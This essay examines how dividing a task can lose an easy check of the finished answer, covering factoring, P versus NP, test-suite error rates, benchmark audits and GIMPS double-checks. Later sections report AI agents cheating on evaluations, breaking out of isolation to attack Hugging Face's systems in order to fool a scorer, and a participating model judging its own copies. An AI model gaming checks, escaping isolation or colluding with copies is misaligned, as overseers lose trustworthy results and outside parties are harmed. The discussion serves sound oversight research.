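# When dividing a task loses an easy check of the whole answer

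## Tasks whose finished answer is easy to check

Some tasks have answers that take enormous work to find but very little to check. The standard example is factoring, which means finding smaller numbers that multiply to give a large one. The overseer of such a task can test the answer without examining how it was reached, whether the work was done by people, ordinary software or AI systems. But large tasks usually need many workers, each returning only one part of the answer, and the easy test for the whole may not work on any of the parts.

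In September 2026 Eric Lu, of the AI company Cognition, announced the two factors of RSA-260, a 260-digit number from an old public factoring challenge. The search took about 4,900 GPU-days (a GPU-day is one graphics processor running for a day), at an estimated cost of $414,000, according to Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*. The blog post *New RSA number factored* gives the number and both factors in full, so anyone can check the result by multiplying the factors, without trusting Lu, his software or the AI coding agents that helped him tune it. The multiplication takes 16,900 single-digit products by the method taught in school, and a computer can do it in far less than a second.

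Suppose an organiser split the search among a thousand workers and gave each a range of candidate factors to try. (Nobody factors a number of this size that way, because there are far too many candidates, but it is the simplest division to picture.) If a worker reports a factor, the organiser can check it with one calculation. If a worker reports finding no factor in their range, the organiser has nothing to multiply. The same report could come from a worker who tried every candidate, one whose program skipped a few million, or one who stopped early. The organiser cannot tell which without repeating the worker's search.

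The multiplication is a *whole-task check*, a test applied to the finished answer of the undivided task. The factor is a *witness*, an object that proves a claim when someone checks it. Here it proves that the number is composite, meaning that it has divisors other than one and itself. Any check requires a *specification*, a statement of what counts as a correct result, and the specification for factoring fits on one line. *Decomposition* means dividing a task into *subtasks* whose results are combined into an answer. *Outcome oversight* means judging work by its final result, as an organiser does by only multiplying the proposed factors. *Process oversight* means judging work by the steps that produced the result, for example by reading the search program or repeating a sample of the ranges.

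### Why finding can cost more than checking

Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier’s Law*, a 2025 essay on AI training, calls this gap the "asymmetry of verification" and gives Sudoku and crosswords as everyday examples. Computer scientists have had an exact version of the idea since the 1970s. Cook (2022), in *The P versus NP Problem*, sets it out in the official description of one of the Clay Mathematics Institute's prize problems. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if the number of steps it takes stays below some fixed power of the length of the input. The class P contains the yes-or-no questions that such an algorithm can answer. The class NP contains the yes-or-no questions where every "yes" has a short certificate that such an algorithm can check. ("Certificate" is the usual word in this field for a witness.)

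In symbols, a set L of inputs belongs to NP if there are a constant k and a polynomial-time checking relation R such that

w is in L exactly when there is some y, of length at most |w|^k, for which R(w, y) holds.

For composite numbers, w is the number, y is a proposed divisor, and R(w, y) holds when y lies strictly between 1 and w and divides w. The limit on the certificate's length matters as much as the quick check, because a certificate too long to read would be useless.

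Satisfiability, the problem Cook used in 1971 to found this part of the theory, shows the gap between checking an answer and finding one. The problem is to decide whether any assignment of values makes a logical formula with n true-or-false variables true. Checking a proposed assignment only requires substituting the values and reading through the formula once. Finding one by trying them all may take 2^n attempts, which is about 10^30 for a hundred variables. Better methods exist, but nobody has found one that runs in polynomial time on every formula, and Cook proved that such a method would give a polynomial-time method for every problem in NP.

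Nobody has proved that finding an answer is harder than checking one, though, so P and NP might be the same class. Most complexity theorists believe that they differ. One of Cook's reasons is that a vast number of programmers and engineers, many with money at stake, have looked for fast algorithms for the hardest NP problems and found none. Polynomial time is also a loose standard for "easy", because it includes algorithms that take n^100 steps, which nobody could run on an input of length ten.

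The gap between checking an answer and finding one does close for some problems. For a long time, a proposed factor gave a quick check that a number was composite, but there was no known quick way to decide whether a number was composite until researchers found a polynomial-time test. The test can establish that a number is composite without producing a factor, so factoring stayed as hard as before. In November 2026 there were rumours that OpenAI or Anthropic had a polynomial-time factoring algorithm, but as the Russian news report *OpenAI и Anthropic заподозрили во взломе RSA* (2026) pointed out, neither company had announced or published one. The public record then was RSA-896, an 896-bit number that Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored that September using about 30 GPU-years, according to Rzeczpospolita's *RSA-2048 złamane przez AI*. A fast algorithm would make factors quick to find, but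 checking them would still take one multiplication.

### Why a failed search proves nothing by itself

The definition of NP requires certificates for "yes" answers but not for "no" answers. If someone looks for a satisfying assignment and finds none, the formula may have none, or the search may have missed one.

Better search methods may not make it easy to check a claim that a formula has no solution. A formula has no satisfying assignment exactly when its negation is a tautology, a formula that is true under every assignment. Cook notes that a standard conjecture, that NP differs from the class of opposite questions (coNP), is equivalent to saying that no formal proof system has short proofs for all tautologies. If the conjecture holds, then for every proof system, some formulas have no solution and no short proof of that fact in the system.

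Cook gives a short certificate for the factoring claim "b has no divisor greater than 1 and below a". It is the complete list of b's prime factors. A checker multiplies them, confirms with the fast test that each one is prime, and checks whether any is below a. This doesn't help the organiser of the range search, because a worker who could attach that certificate to a report of an empty range would already have solved the entire task.

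Some problems have a good witness whether the answer is yes or no. McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues (2010), in *Certifying Algorithms*, use the example of bipartite graphs. A graph is a set of points with lines joining some of them, and it is bipartite if every point can be coloured red or green so that each line joins a red point to a green one. If the answer is yes, the colouring is the witness. If the answer is no, the witness is a closed loop with an odd number of lines. Colours must alternate along the loop, so the last point would have the same colour as the first, which it is joined to. The person checking only needs to see that this loop rules out a colouring, and doesn't need to know the theorem that every non-bipartite graph contains such a loop.

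Often only one of a task's possible answers is easy to check, so an overseer has to work out for each one what object, if any, would prove it.

### Four kinds of whole-task check

McConnell and colleagues describe certifying programs, which give the user a way to check each answer. An ordinary program takes an input x and returns an output y, and the user can't tell whether a bug has corrupted y. A certifying program also returns a witness w, and a separate, much simpler program, the checker, accepts x, y and w only if w proves that y is right for x. Acceptance proves that this one output is correct, however unreliable the program that produced it. The user still has to trust the checker and understand why w proves the claim, which McConnell and colleagues consider as important as the checker's simplicity. A rejection doesn't prove that y is wrong, because the fault may be only in the witness,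 so the user will sometimes throw away a correct answer. They count more than a hundred certifying algorithms, but for many problems nobody has yet thought of a suitable witness.

For a **machine-checked proof**, the worker writes the proof in a formal language, and a program such as the proof assistant Lean confirms that every step follows by the rules. Finding the proof may take years, but checking it takes time polynomial in its length. One example from McConnell and colleagues is a formal proof that an implementation of Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding shortest paths, is correct. Such a proof covers every input the program could receive, whereas a witness, such as the two factors of RSA-260, covers only one. A pass proves the statement, but only as somebody formalised it, which may differ from what the overseer wanted. A guarantee about a running program also depends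 on the compiler, the operating system and the processor. Proving a whole program correct takes a lot of work, and *How to Trust the Output of Your Program*, from the Max Planck Institute for Informatics, calls it impractical for most real-world software. It recommends having the complicated program produce witnesses and formally proving only the small checker correct.

A programmer who asks an AI system for a function can check it with a test suite, a collection of inputs whose correct outputs are already known. *LLM’s Verification Problem* (2026) lists code among the tasks that are easy to check, but adds that automatically generated tests work for larger systems only "to an extent". Passing the tests is evidence that the function is correct. It would be proof if the tests covered every input and were themselves correct, but a function of two 64-bit numbers has 2^128 possible inputs, and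 a suite tries perhaps a few hundred. McConnell and colleagues cite the Pentium bug, a division error in a 1990s Intel processor, as one that testing missed. A wrong answer that passes a check is called a *false accept*, and test suites are the kind of check most prone to them.

**Comparison with a reference system.** Sometimes the overseer already has a *reference oracle*, an older program or a slow and simple one that gives right answers. Lecture slides from Aarhus University, also titled *Certifying Algorithms*, describe the usual form, in which the tester runs the new fast algorithm and the simple slow one on the same inputs and compares the results. The slow one can only handle small inputs, so agreement is evidence, but not proof, that the fast one is right on large inputs. Both programs might also share a mistake.

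An answer key is a reference of this sort too. *rethinking verifiability*, an essay on AI agents, gives the example of competition mathematics, where the answer is a short expression. A marker with the key can check an answer in a second, but without it, checking is nearly as hard as solving the problem, because the marker more or less has to work through the derivation. How easy an answer is to check can therefore depend on what the checker has available, even when the task and the answer are the same.

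### Why overseers divide tasks anyway

Often the task is too big to do in one piece. For RSA-250, an earlier number in the same challenge, Boudot, Gaudry and colleagues (2020), in *Factorization of RSA-250*, put the computing at roughly 2,700 core-years, or 2,700 years on a single processor core. They spread the work over machines in France, Germany and the United States, and could still check the answer with one multiplication.

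Others divide tasks to help with thinking and with supervising it. *Factored Cognition*, a project of the AI research organisation Ought, starts from a thought experiment. You have fifteen minutes to answer a question, and you can delegate up to a hundred tasks to copies of yourself. Each copy also has fifteen minutes but runs so fast that its answer arrives at once, so you can gain 25 hours of thinking. Each copy can then have a hundred assistants of its own, and so on. Factored cognition means breaking learning and reasoning into many small, mostly independent tasks, done by workers who don't need to know the larger task. The practical appeal for Ought was that a person can demonstrate a small task with little context, so a machine-learning system can learn to imitate it.

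In an essay of April 2022, Ought tied the idea to process oversight. A supervisor can judge whether each step towards a long-range policy forecast was sensible without waiting thirty years to see whether the forecast was any good. One of the essay's examples is a person wondering whether to take iron supplements. No quick test exists for the final advice, but a careful reader can check a study's paper in minutes to see whether it was a randomised trial and whether it looked at people like the person asking. Decomposition works best in cases like this, because it creates checks that the whole task lacked.

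In *Intelligent AI Delegation* (February 2026), Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind proposed "contract-first decomposition" as a binding constraint on networks of AI agents that hand work to one another and to people. A delegator may hand over a task only if it has a precise way to verify the outcome. If a subtask's output is too subjective, costly or complex to verify, the delegator keeps dividing it until each unit of work matches an available check, such as a formal proof or an automated unit test. The rule is called "contract-first" because verification comes first and determines how finely to divide the work.

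This seems sound as engineering discipline, and it rules out a common failure, in which someone assigns work before deciding how to tell whether it is done. The framework also allows checks other than direct inspection, such as a cryptographic proof that a particular program ran correctly on a particular input. In principle, such a proof would cover even a report that a range is empty, though it would take extra computation and the program itself would have to be right.

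But the instruction to keep dividing rests on an assumption, namely that smaller parts are easier to verify. It helps to write down what that requires. Let v(T) be the cost of checking the result of task T. Dividing T into T1, …, Tn makes checking cheaper overall only if

v(T1) + … + v(Tn) + c < v(T),

where c is the cost of checking that correct parts really do add up to a correct whole. Tomašev and colleagues require something weaker, that each unit eventually come within reach of some available check. They propose the rule as part of a framework and do not test it.

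The inequality looks plausible for the iron supplements but fails badly for the range search. The right-hand side is one multiplication. The left-hand side is the work of checking a thousand reports, and a report of an empty range takes about as much work to check as to produce. Under the rule, the next step is to divide such a subtask again. But halving every range halves the work of re-searching each one and doubles the number of ranges, so the total work stays the same. If the division continues until every range holds a single candidate, each check is trivial, but there are as many checks as candidates.

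AI safety researchers disagree about whether such cases are rare or typical. *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* discusses HCH, Paul Christiano's scheme in which a person passes subquestions to AI systems, which pass on smaller ones until the questions are small enough to answer at once. It argues that handing AI safety research to AI systems makes total sense if "verification is generally easy", but that it probably isn't, because buyers who don't know what to look for end up with goods that are bad in ways they never notice. *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* argues that everyday experience is a biased guide, because people choose and outsource problems whose results are easy to check, and so remember those. On this account, the hard cases are claims that must hold for every possible input, especially when an adversary is looking for the input that fools the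 checker. "No candidate in this range divides the number" is such a claim, since it must hold for every candidate.

Tomašev and colleagues themselves describe a related difficulty in their discussion of security. An agent that screens one subtask at a time will have trouble spotting a malicious project, because someone can split the project into pieces that each look harmless and cause harm only when their results are combined. Each piece is then harder to judge than the whole, and splitting it further makes the problem worse. When does dividing a task make its result easier to verify, and when does it replace one easy check with many difficult ones?

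## What a passed check of the finished answer establishes

An overseer can lose a good check by dividing a task only if the whole task had one. Checking a proposed factorization by multiplying the two factors never accepts a wrong answer. But most checks of a whole task accept some wrong answers, reject some correct ones, and leave out things the overseer cares about. The true-accept rate τ (tau) is the share of correct answers that pass, and the false-accept rate f is the share of wrong answers that pass.

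### How much confidence a pass gives

Suppose a test suite accepts every correct program and 2% of wrong ones. The chance that a passing program is correct depends on both that 2% and the base rate, the proportion of candidates that were correct before anyone ran the tests. A programmer can't conclude from the 2% alone that a passing program has a 98% chance of being correct, because the 2% is a share of the wrong programs, not of the passing ones.

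Suppose the tests pass every correct program and 2% of wrong ones. If 100 of 1,000 candidate programs are correct, all 100 pass along with 18 of the 900 wrong ones, so a program that passes has about an 85% chance of being correct. If only 10 of the 1,000 are correct, those 10 pass along with about 20 of the 990 wrong ones, and the chance falls to about 34%.

With p for the base rate, the general formula is

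P(correct, given a pass) = τp / (τp + f(1 − p)).

The same calculation is easier in odds. A pass multiplies the odds that the answer is correct by τ/f, which here is 50. Odds of 1 to 9 become 50 to 9, or 85%, and odds of 1 to 99 become 50 to 99, or 34%. If f is zero, a pass proves the answer correct, however low the base rate. Wrongful rejections make a pass weaker evidence. If the tests rejected half of the correct programs, a pass would multiply the odds by only 25, and the two probabilities would fall to 74% and 20%.

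An overseer can estimate τ and f by running the check on answers already known to be right or wrong. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026), a study of how to divide computing between generating AI answers and checking them, does this with a small trial, typically 8 to 64 attempts at each of a set of tasks. Showing that f is low requires a fair number of wrong answers. If the check rejects all of 150 wrong answers, the overseer can be about 95% confident that f is below 2%, because if f were 2%, the check would reject all 150 just under 5% of the time.

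The wrong answers in the trial should also come from the kind of worker the overseer will use. On three sets of coding problems, Iyengar found that f rose with the ability of the model that wrote the programs, meaning that a stronger model's mistakes passed more often. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found that among programs that had passed the usual tests, those from weaker models were more often wrong. Both findings can be true because a stronger model makes fewer mistakes, which can outweigh its higher f.

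### Why trying until something passes doesn't help

Generating candidates with an AI system takes little effort, so an overseer might keep generating programs until one passes. If the base rate is 1%, this raises the chance of having something to submit, but confidence in the program that passes stays at 34%, because every thousand candidates add about 10 correct programs and 20 wrong ones to those that pass.

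Iyengar gives an exact formula. Write a = τp for the chance that a candidate is both correct and accepted, and s = τp + f(1 − p) for the chance that it is accepted at all. If the overseer draws N candidates and submits one of those that pass, the chance that the submitted answer is correct is

S = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N).

The first factor is the confidence that a pass gives, and it doesn't depend on N. The second is the chance that at least one candidate passes, which approaches 1 as N grows. In the example, ten candidates give about a 9% chance of submitting a correct program, a hundred give 32%, and no number gives more than 34%. A thousand candidates almost certainly include a correct program, but the overseer can't tell it from the wrong ones that also passed.

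The formula assumes that every attempt at a task has the same chance of success, which is reasonable for a single task. Across many tasks, a larger number of failures before a pass suggests that the task is hard, which makes the passing answer less likely to be correct. Suppose that half of an overseer's tasks have a base rate of 10% and half have 1%, and that nobody knows which are which. A program that passes on the first attempt is correct about 74% of the time. One that passes after fifty failures is correct about 35% of the time, because by then the task is almost certainly hard.

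Stroebl and colleagues measured how much this matters on HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises. They generated 200 programs per exercise with each of several models, used the original tests as the check, and used a much larger test suite to decide which programs were correct. They gave one point for a correct program and subtracted between zero and eight points for a wrong one that passed. Even when they treated computing as free, the best number of attempts was often five or fewer. When the penalty was more than one point, the best number for some weak models was zero. The models are old, but the arithmetic applies to any model and any check with f above zero.

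Adding more checkers works when their mistakes are independent. If a second test suite had the same error rates and missed 2% of wrong programs independently of the first, passing both would raise the odds that a program is correct from 1 to 99 to 2,500 to 99, or a 96% probability. But checkers of the same kind tend to share mistakes. In Iyengar's data, a third of the wrong answers to a set of mathematics problems were accepted by at least six of eight language models acting as judges.

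When judges share mistakes, a majority vote can make a pass less informative than one judge's approval. Suppose each judge accepts a correct answer 80% of the time, and that 30% of wrong answers are deceptive enough to fool each judge 60% of the time, while the rest never fool any judge. If half of all answers are correct, an answer approved by one judge has an 82% chance of being correct. A majority of very many judges would accept every correct answer but also every deceptive one, so an answer they approved would have only a 77% chance. In general, voting lowers confidence when it increases false accepts by a larger factor than true accepts. Iyengar found that real AI judges met this condition on the mathematics problems but not on GPQA, a set of science questions.

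The same problem arises when an AI system tries to refute a claim and fails. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), which describes a method for doing economic theory with AI agents, treats a failed refutation as evidence for the claim rather than proof. If the agent that proposed an argument and the agent that tried to refute it both accept the same false lemma, neither will detect the error.

### How often real tests are wrong

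Test suites make both kinds of error. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), an early study of repeated sampling, attributes these errors partly to the tests treating the program as a black box, trying some inputs and looking only at the outputs. Few programmers know τ or f for their own tests. The best evidence comes from coding benchmarks, fixed sets of programming tasks that researchers use to compare AI systems, because people have audited some of them.

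SWE-bench Verified contains 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. The AI system gets a description of a fault and the code from before the fix, and writes a change to correct it. Hidden tests then check whether the fault is gone and the rest of the code still works. "Verified" refers to a 2024 review in which software engineers checked 1,699 problems, with three engineers on each, and kept the 500 that seemed sound.

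OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of those problems, chosen because OpenAI's o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details of a particular solution, and in 18.8% they checked for features missing from the description. In one problem, the tests load a function called "get_annotation", which is not named in the description, so a working fix fails unless its author happens to use the same name. In another, the tests cover three faults, but the description mentions only one.

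Flaws like these lower τ. The audit provides almost no information about f, because a test that lets bad work through would rarely leave a problem on a list of repeated failures. The 59.4% shouldn't be applied to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI audited only 138 of the 500 problems. It comes to about 82 problems, or 16% of the 500. Epoch AI, an independent evaluator, now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

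OpenAI also found that every leading model it examined could reproduce some of the original fixes or problem texts, so these must have been in the models' training data. A remembered fix still removes the fault, so the pass is evidence about the code. But it is poor evidence that the model could fix an unfamiliar fault, which is what readers of benchmark scores usually want to know.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it in July 2026. By then, the best models' pass rate on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspect. AI agents reviewed these, with a researcher making the final judgment, and 200 were found to be broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Experienced engineers, five to a task, found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI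 withdrew its recommendation.

This audit covers overly strict tests and incomplete task descriptions, which lead to rejections of correct work. It also includes tests with low coverage, which can pass an unfinished fix because they don't fully check the requested feature. Low coverage was the problem the engineers named most often for about 69 tasks, or 9.4% of the benchmark, while the AI-assisted review put the figure at about 30 tasks, or 4.1%. Neither figure is a false-accept rate, because low coverage lets bad work pass only when a worker makes a mistake the tests don't catch. Both reviews looked only at tasks flagged by a filter that relied partly on records of failed attempts, so the filter may have missed tests that let bad work through.

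A pass rate of 80.3% is a little suspicious. Even by the lower count of flawed tasks, only 72.6% of the tasks had no known flaws, so the best model must have passed some of the flawed ones. It may have happened to meet an unstated requirement, reproduced the original solution from its training data, or passed because the tests checked too little.

### What the tests leave out

A program can pass all its tests and still be one that nobody wants. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers of three SWE-bench Verified projects to review 296 AI-written changes as they would any other contribution. The changes came from five models and covered 95 problems. METR did not tell the reviewers whether a person or a model had written each change. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

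That figure already allows for the reviewers' inconsistency. METR mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years before, and the reviewers accepted only 68% of them, so METR counted a 34% acceptance rate for a model as 50%. After this adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate averaged 24 percentage points below the automated score.

Some of the rejected changes failed to fix the fault or broke other code, and those are false accepts on any reading. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Whether the tests were wrong to pass these depends on the specification. They are correct if the task was to remove the fault, but not if it was to produce something the project could use. The same tests on the same programs therefore have a higher false-accept rate under the second specification, and an overseer has to settle which specification is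 meant before quoting a rate.

METR cautions that this does not show a limit on what AI systems can do. Each model had one attempt with no feedback, whereas a human contributor would normally revise the work after review. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later models may write code that maintainers like better.

The maintainers also reviewed 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found a wrongly rejected change for only one problem. OpenAI's 59.4% is much higher, but it measures something different. METR checked whether the tests had rejected any usable change that a model had written, while OpenAI checked whether they would reject a correct change if someone wrote one. OpenAI had also picked the problems that a model kept failing, where unfair tests are most likely.

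Formal proof can bring f close to zero for whatever the specification covers, but the specification can still leave out something important. *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) presents a system in which an AI model writes programs in Dafny, a language whose verifier tries to prove that a program meets its specification. For example, the specification for a program that adds the whole numbers from 1 to n requires n to be at least zero and the result to equal n(n + 1)/2. If the verifier accepts the program, the result is right for every permitted n.

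They gave the system 250 programming-competition problems with formal specifications, then ran Python translations of the proved programs on the competition's own tests, which include time and memory limits.

| Difficulty | Problems | Proved correct | Of those, passed the tests | Too slow | Too much memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 100 | 75 | 32 | 39 | 4 |
| Medium | 100 | 52 | 6 | 44 | 2 |

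None of the proved programs failed by giving a wrong answer. The specifications described the correct output but generally set no limits on speed or memory, so the system could write slow programs that were easy to prove. Some of the slowness came from the translation into Python, so the programs were less inefficient than the counts suggest. Still, Breen and colleagues conclude that success in proving and success in testing measure different things. An overseer who needs a fast and correct program needs both checks, or a specification that limits running time.

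Specifications can also be wrong. When Breen and colleagues had a language model compare their 250 specifications with the original problem statements, it flagged 14 that needed correcting.

### Agents that pass without doing the task

The calculations so far cover only accidental false accepts, in which a worker makes a mistake and the tests miss it. False accepts can be more common when a worker looks for ways to pass without doing the task. Suppose that accidental mistakes pass 2% of the time, but an agent that can't solve a task finds some improper way to pass 20% of the time. At a base rate of 10%, the probability that a passing answer is correct falls from 85% to about 36%. A trial with ordinary mistakes wouldn't reveal this drop, because it measures only the 2% rate.

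METR (2026) ran into this problem in June 2026 while evaluating GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. METR reports a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. It defines cheating as improving a score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids, instead of solving the task as intended. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated at a higher rate than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same software.

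The time horizon depends heavily on how METR scores those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | more than 270 hours | not given |

The highest estimate is more than twenty times the lowest. Counting a cheat as a failure may understate the model's ability, because it might have solved the task by proper means if it had tried. Discarding the cheats leaves no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, which is why the interval is so wide. Counting them as successes measures how well the model gets past the tests as much as how well it programs. METR does not consider any of the three estimates a robust measurement of what the model can do. It also notes that the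 wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the cheating rate depends partly on the test. All three estimates depend on METR spotting the cheating, which the pass or fail result alone would not have shown.

The following month, OpenAI was testing agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, on cybersecurity problems when some of them went much further and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR (2026) investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, supposedly isolated from one another, had found a way to communicate, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. The attack grew out of joint projects to find a general way to fool or tamper with the automated scorer. In METR's reading, it seemed mainly motivated by understanding how the scorer worked, not by stealing the answer keys.

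A stolen answer key helps only with the problems it covers, and an overseer can replace them. A way to fool the scorer would work on every problem the scorer marks, including new ones, even if the answers stayed secret, so f for the whole test could approach 100%.

Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) adds that some of the problems were impossible to solve. For an impossible problem the base rate is zero, so the formula gives zero confidence in a pass, however good the scorer is, and any answer that passes must be a false accept. An overseer could mix in a few tasks known to have no solution and treat any pass on them as a sign that something is wrong with the worker or the check. This method would miss an agent that recognised the impossible tasks and behaved well on them.

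The three investigators had far too little time to read all of the agents' records, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the hacks. They noticed no specific case of it lying in its analysis, but wrote that they were not confident they would have detected one. *Theorist Toolbox* discusses errors that a proposer and a checker share by accident. A model that checks the conduct of its own copies may also share a motive with them.

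Multiplying proposed factors gives an agent much less to exploit than software tests do, because the overseer needs only two numbers from the agent. Software tests usually have to run the agent's code, which gives the agent some access to whatever surrounds the test. Breen and colleagues had to guard against a similar problem with proofs. Their system rejects any submission that weakens the original specification or tells the verifier to accept a step without proof. A language model then looks for subtler tricks, such as rewriting a condition so that it is always true. If developers also reward a model during training for passing a check like this, they may teach it to look for gaps in the check, a problem covered in the later discussion of training.

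### Damage that the finished answer doesn't show

An agent can also do the task properly and pass an accurate check, but cause harm along the way. For example, the score on a cybersecurity problem doesn't show whether the agent broke into another company's systems while working on it. A check for side effects has to cover what the agent changed besides the answer.

AppWorld, a test environment from 2024, does some of this. The paper *ProST* (2025) describes it as a simulation of nine everyday applications, including Gmail, Venmo, Spotify and a file system, with 750 tasks. On average, a task involves 1.8 applications and 9.8 calls to them, which an agent makes by writing about 50 lines of code. The agent passes only if every statement that people have written by hand for the task is true of the final contents of the database. Li, Lu and colleagues (2026) note in *DelegateEval* that this check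 covers unintended changes as well as completion.

Suppose a user asks an agent to repay a friend $20 through Venmo. A narrow test would check only for a $20 payment to the friend. A broader test of the final state can also require that there is no second payment and that the user's emails, notes and files are as they were before. An agent that repaid the friend but also deleted an email would pass the narrow test and fail the broader one. The test writer doesn't have to predict that accident, only to list the changes the task calls for and forbid all others. The agent can pass by any sequence of steps that ends in an acceptable state.

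This is practical in AppWorld because everything that can change in the simulation is in a database that the evaluation can read. An agent working for a real company can change other companies' systems or a customer's opinion of the company, and the overseer has no database that would show those changes.

Even in a closed simulation, a check that compares the state before the task with the state afterwards must give the same result for any two runs that start and end alike. So it can't detect harm from a change that the agent made and then reversed. An agent might make a private folder public for ten minutes and then make it private again. The final settings would look correct, although strangers could have copied everything in the folder.

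Reading data also leaves it unchanged. Li and colleagues discuss agents that serve outside clients on one person's behalf, and their examples of improper conduct include reading that person's private email and disclosing one client's code to another. If the mail program doesn't mark messages as read, an agent could search the whole mailbox for a single address without changing anything in it. A disclosure may leave a sent message in the records, but restoring the records doesn't undo the disclosure once someone outside has a copy.

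Poor judgment can be just as hard to see in the result. Li and colleagues cite SocialReasoning-Bench, which tests agents on scheduling and negotiation. It assesses both the final agreement and whether the agents used the available information and explored better options. An agent that accepts the first offer may get a reasonable price by luck, and the signed agreement would look the same as a careful negotiator's. Li and colleagues propose testing for misuse of permissions and mixing of clients' material, but have not yet built the dataset or run the experiments.

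A final check can detect some of these harms if overseers keep a log that the agent cannot alter. The log would record both the temporary change to the folder and the search through the mailbox. But an entry showing that the agent opened a message doesn't show whether the task required it. To decide that, someone has to look at what the agent was doing at the time.

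## Dividing a search into ranges

Multiplication is a perfect check on proposed factors, so any difficulty that appears when an organiser splits up the search must come from the splitting. A small number is enough to show this. To factor 8,051, an organiser only has to try the primes up to 89, because a composite number always has a prime factor no larger than its square root, and the square root of 8,051 is just under 90. The organiser shares these 24 primes among three workers.

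| Worker | Range | Primes to try | Correct report | Report if the third worker slips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2–29 | 10 | nothing | nothing |
| Second | 31–59 | 7 | nothing | nothing |
| Third | 61–89 | 7 | 83 | nothing |

If the third worker reports 83, the organiser divides 8,051 by 83, gets 97, and confirms that 83 × 97 = 8,051. The organiser doesn't have to check the other two reports, because the factorization would be just as certain if those workers had skipped every division.

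If the third worker makes a mistake when dividing by 83, all three workers report finding no factor, and 8,051 looks prime. The faulty report looks the same as the two correct ones. A fast primality test would show that someone missed a factor, but not which worker did. Confirming the three reports means repeating all 24 divisions, the entire original task.

The same thing happens in any search that an organiser divides by range. Let S be the set of candidates, divided into ranges S1, …, Sn. Then

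a solution exists in S exactly when one exists in S1, or in S2, …, or in Sn;

no solution exists in S exactly when none exists in S1, and none in S2, …, and none in Sn.

A witness from a single range proves that a solution exists. But there is no solution only if every range is empty, and an empty range contains no witness. If there is only one solution, n − 1 of the n workers have no witness to return, even if they searched correctly.

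The ranges also have to cover all the candidates. If the organiser had carelessly given the third worker the range 61–79, three faultless workers would have missed 83 between them. (The gaps at 30 and 60 do no harm, since neither number is prime.)

How much the empty reports matter depends on what the organiser wants. If the organiser only wants to find a solution, and thinks it equally likely to be anywhere, the chance of missing it equals the share of candidates that workers skipped or got wrong. Duvos relied on this in *Re: RSA-130 Falls to NFS* (1996), a message to the cypherpunks mailing list, when somebody asked about hostile volunteers. He recalled an attack on SSL, an encryption system for web traffic, in which the plan was sound but the key never turned up when the organisers merged the results. He proposed giving each area to several randomly chosen volunteers and making the software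 hard to tamper with. He thought that if 10,000 volunteers each searched 0.01% of the keys, quite a few of them would have to conspire to create a serious chance of missing the right one. But if the organiser wants to announce that there is no solution, one bad report out of 10,000 can make the announcement false.

### Repeating the search

Since 1996, volunteers in the Great Internet Mersenne Prime Search (GIMPS) have looked for Mersenne primes, which are primes of the form 2^P − 1, where P is also prime. A central server assigns the volunteers exponents to test. Almost all of the numbers are composite, so volunteers almost always report that they found no prime. Only 52 Mersenne primes are known.

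Some of the "composite" reports include a factor as proof, which anyone can confirm with a short calculation. GIMPS's *Mathematics and Research Strategy* gives the example of 47, which divides 2^23 − 1. The server verifies every factor that volunteers report, according to *Double check*, a reference page on the project's methods. But many of the numbers have no factor small enough to find, and volunteers long tested these with the Lucas–Lehmer test. The test starts with 4, then repeatedly squares the current value, subtracts 2 and keeps the remainder after division by 2^P − 1. The number is prime exactly when the remainder is zero after P − 2 rounds. For P = 7 the values are 4, 14, 67, 42, 111 and 0, so 127 is prime. For P = 11 the test ends at 1,736, so 2,047 is composite.

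The value 1,736 is not a witness, because the only way to check it is to repeat the nine rounds. The factor 23, by contrast, proves that 2,047 is composite with one division. A mistake in any round would almost certainly have led to another non-zero value, and so to the same verdict. A faulty test will therefore usually give "composite", whether the number is composite or prime.

GIMPS dealt with this by running every test twice. The volunteer's computer sent in the last 64 bits of the final value, and GIMPS accepted the result once another run had produced the same 64 bits. If the two disagreed, it ordered further runs until two matched. Each run began from a randomly shifted version of the starting value, so a bug in the program was very unlikely to produce the same wrong result twice. The second run took as long as the first and usually came about eight years later. These double-checks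 showed that about 1.5% of the tests that had seemed to run smoothly were wrong, as were about 50% of those during which the software had reported an error.

For a single exponent, an error rate of 1.5% hardly matters. For an exponent near 10 million whose number has no factor below 2^64, GIMPS estimates a 1 in 91,623 chance that the number is prime. The chance that a smooth first test missed a prime is then about 1 in 6 million. Over a million such tests, though, the chance of missing at least one prime would be about 15%.

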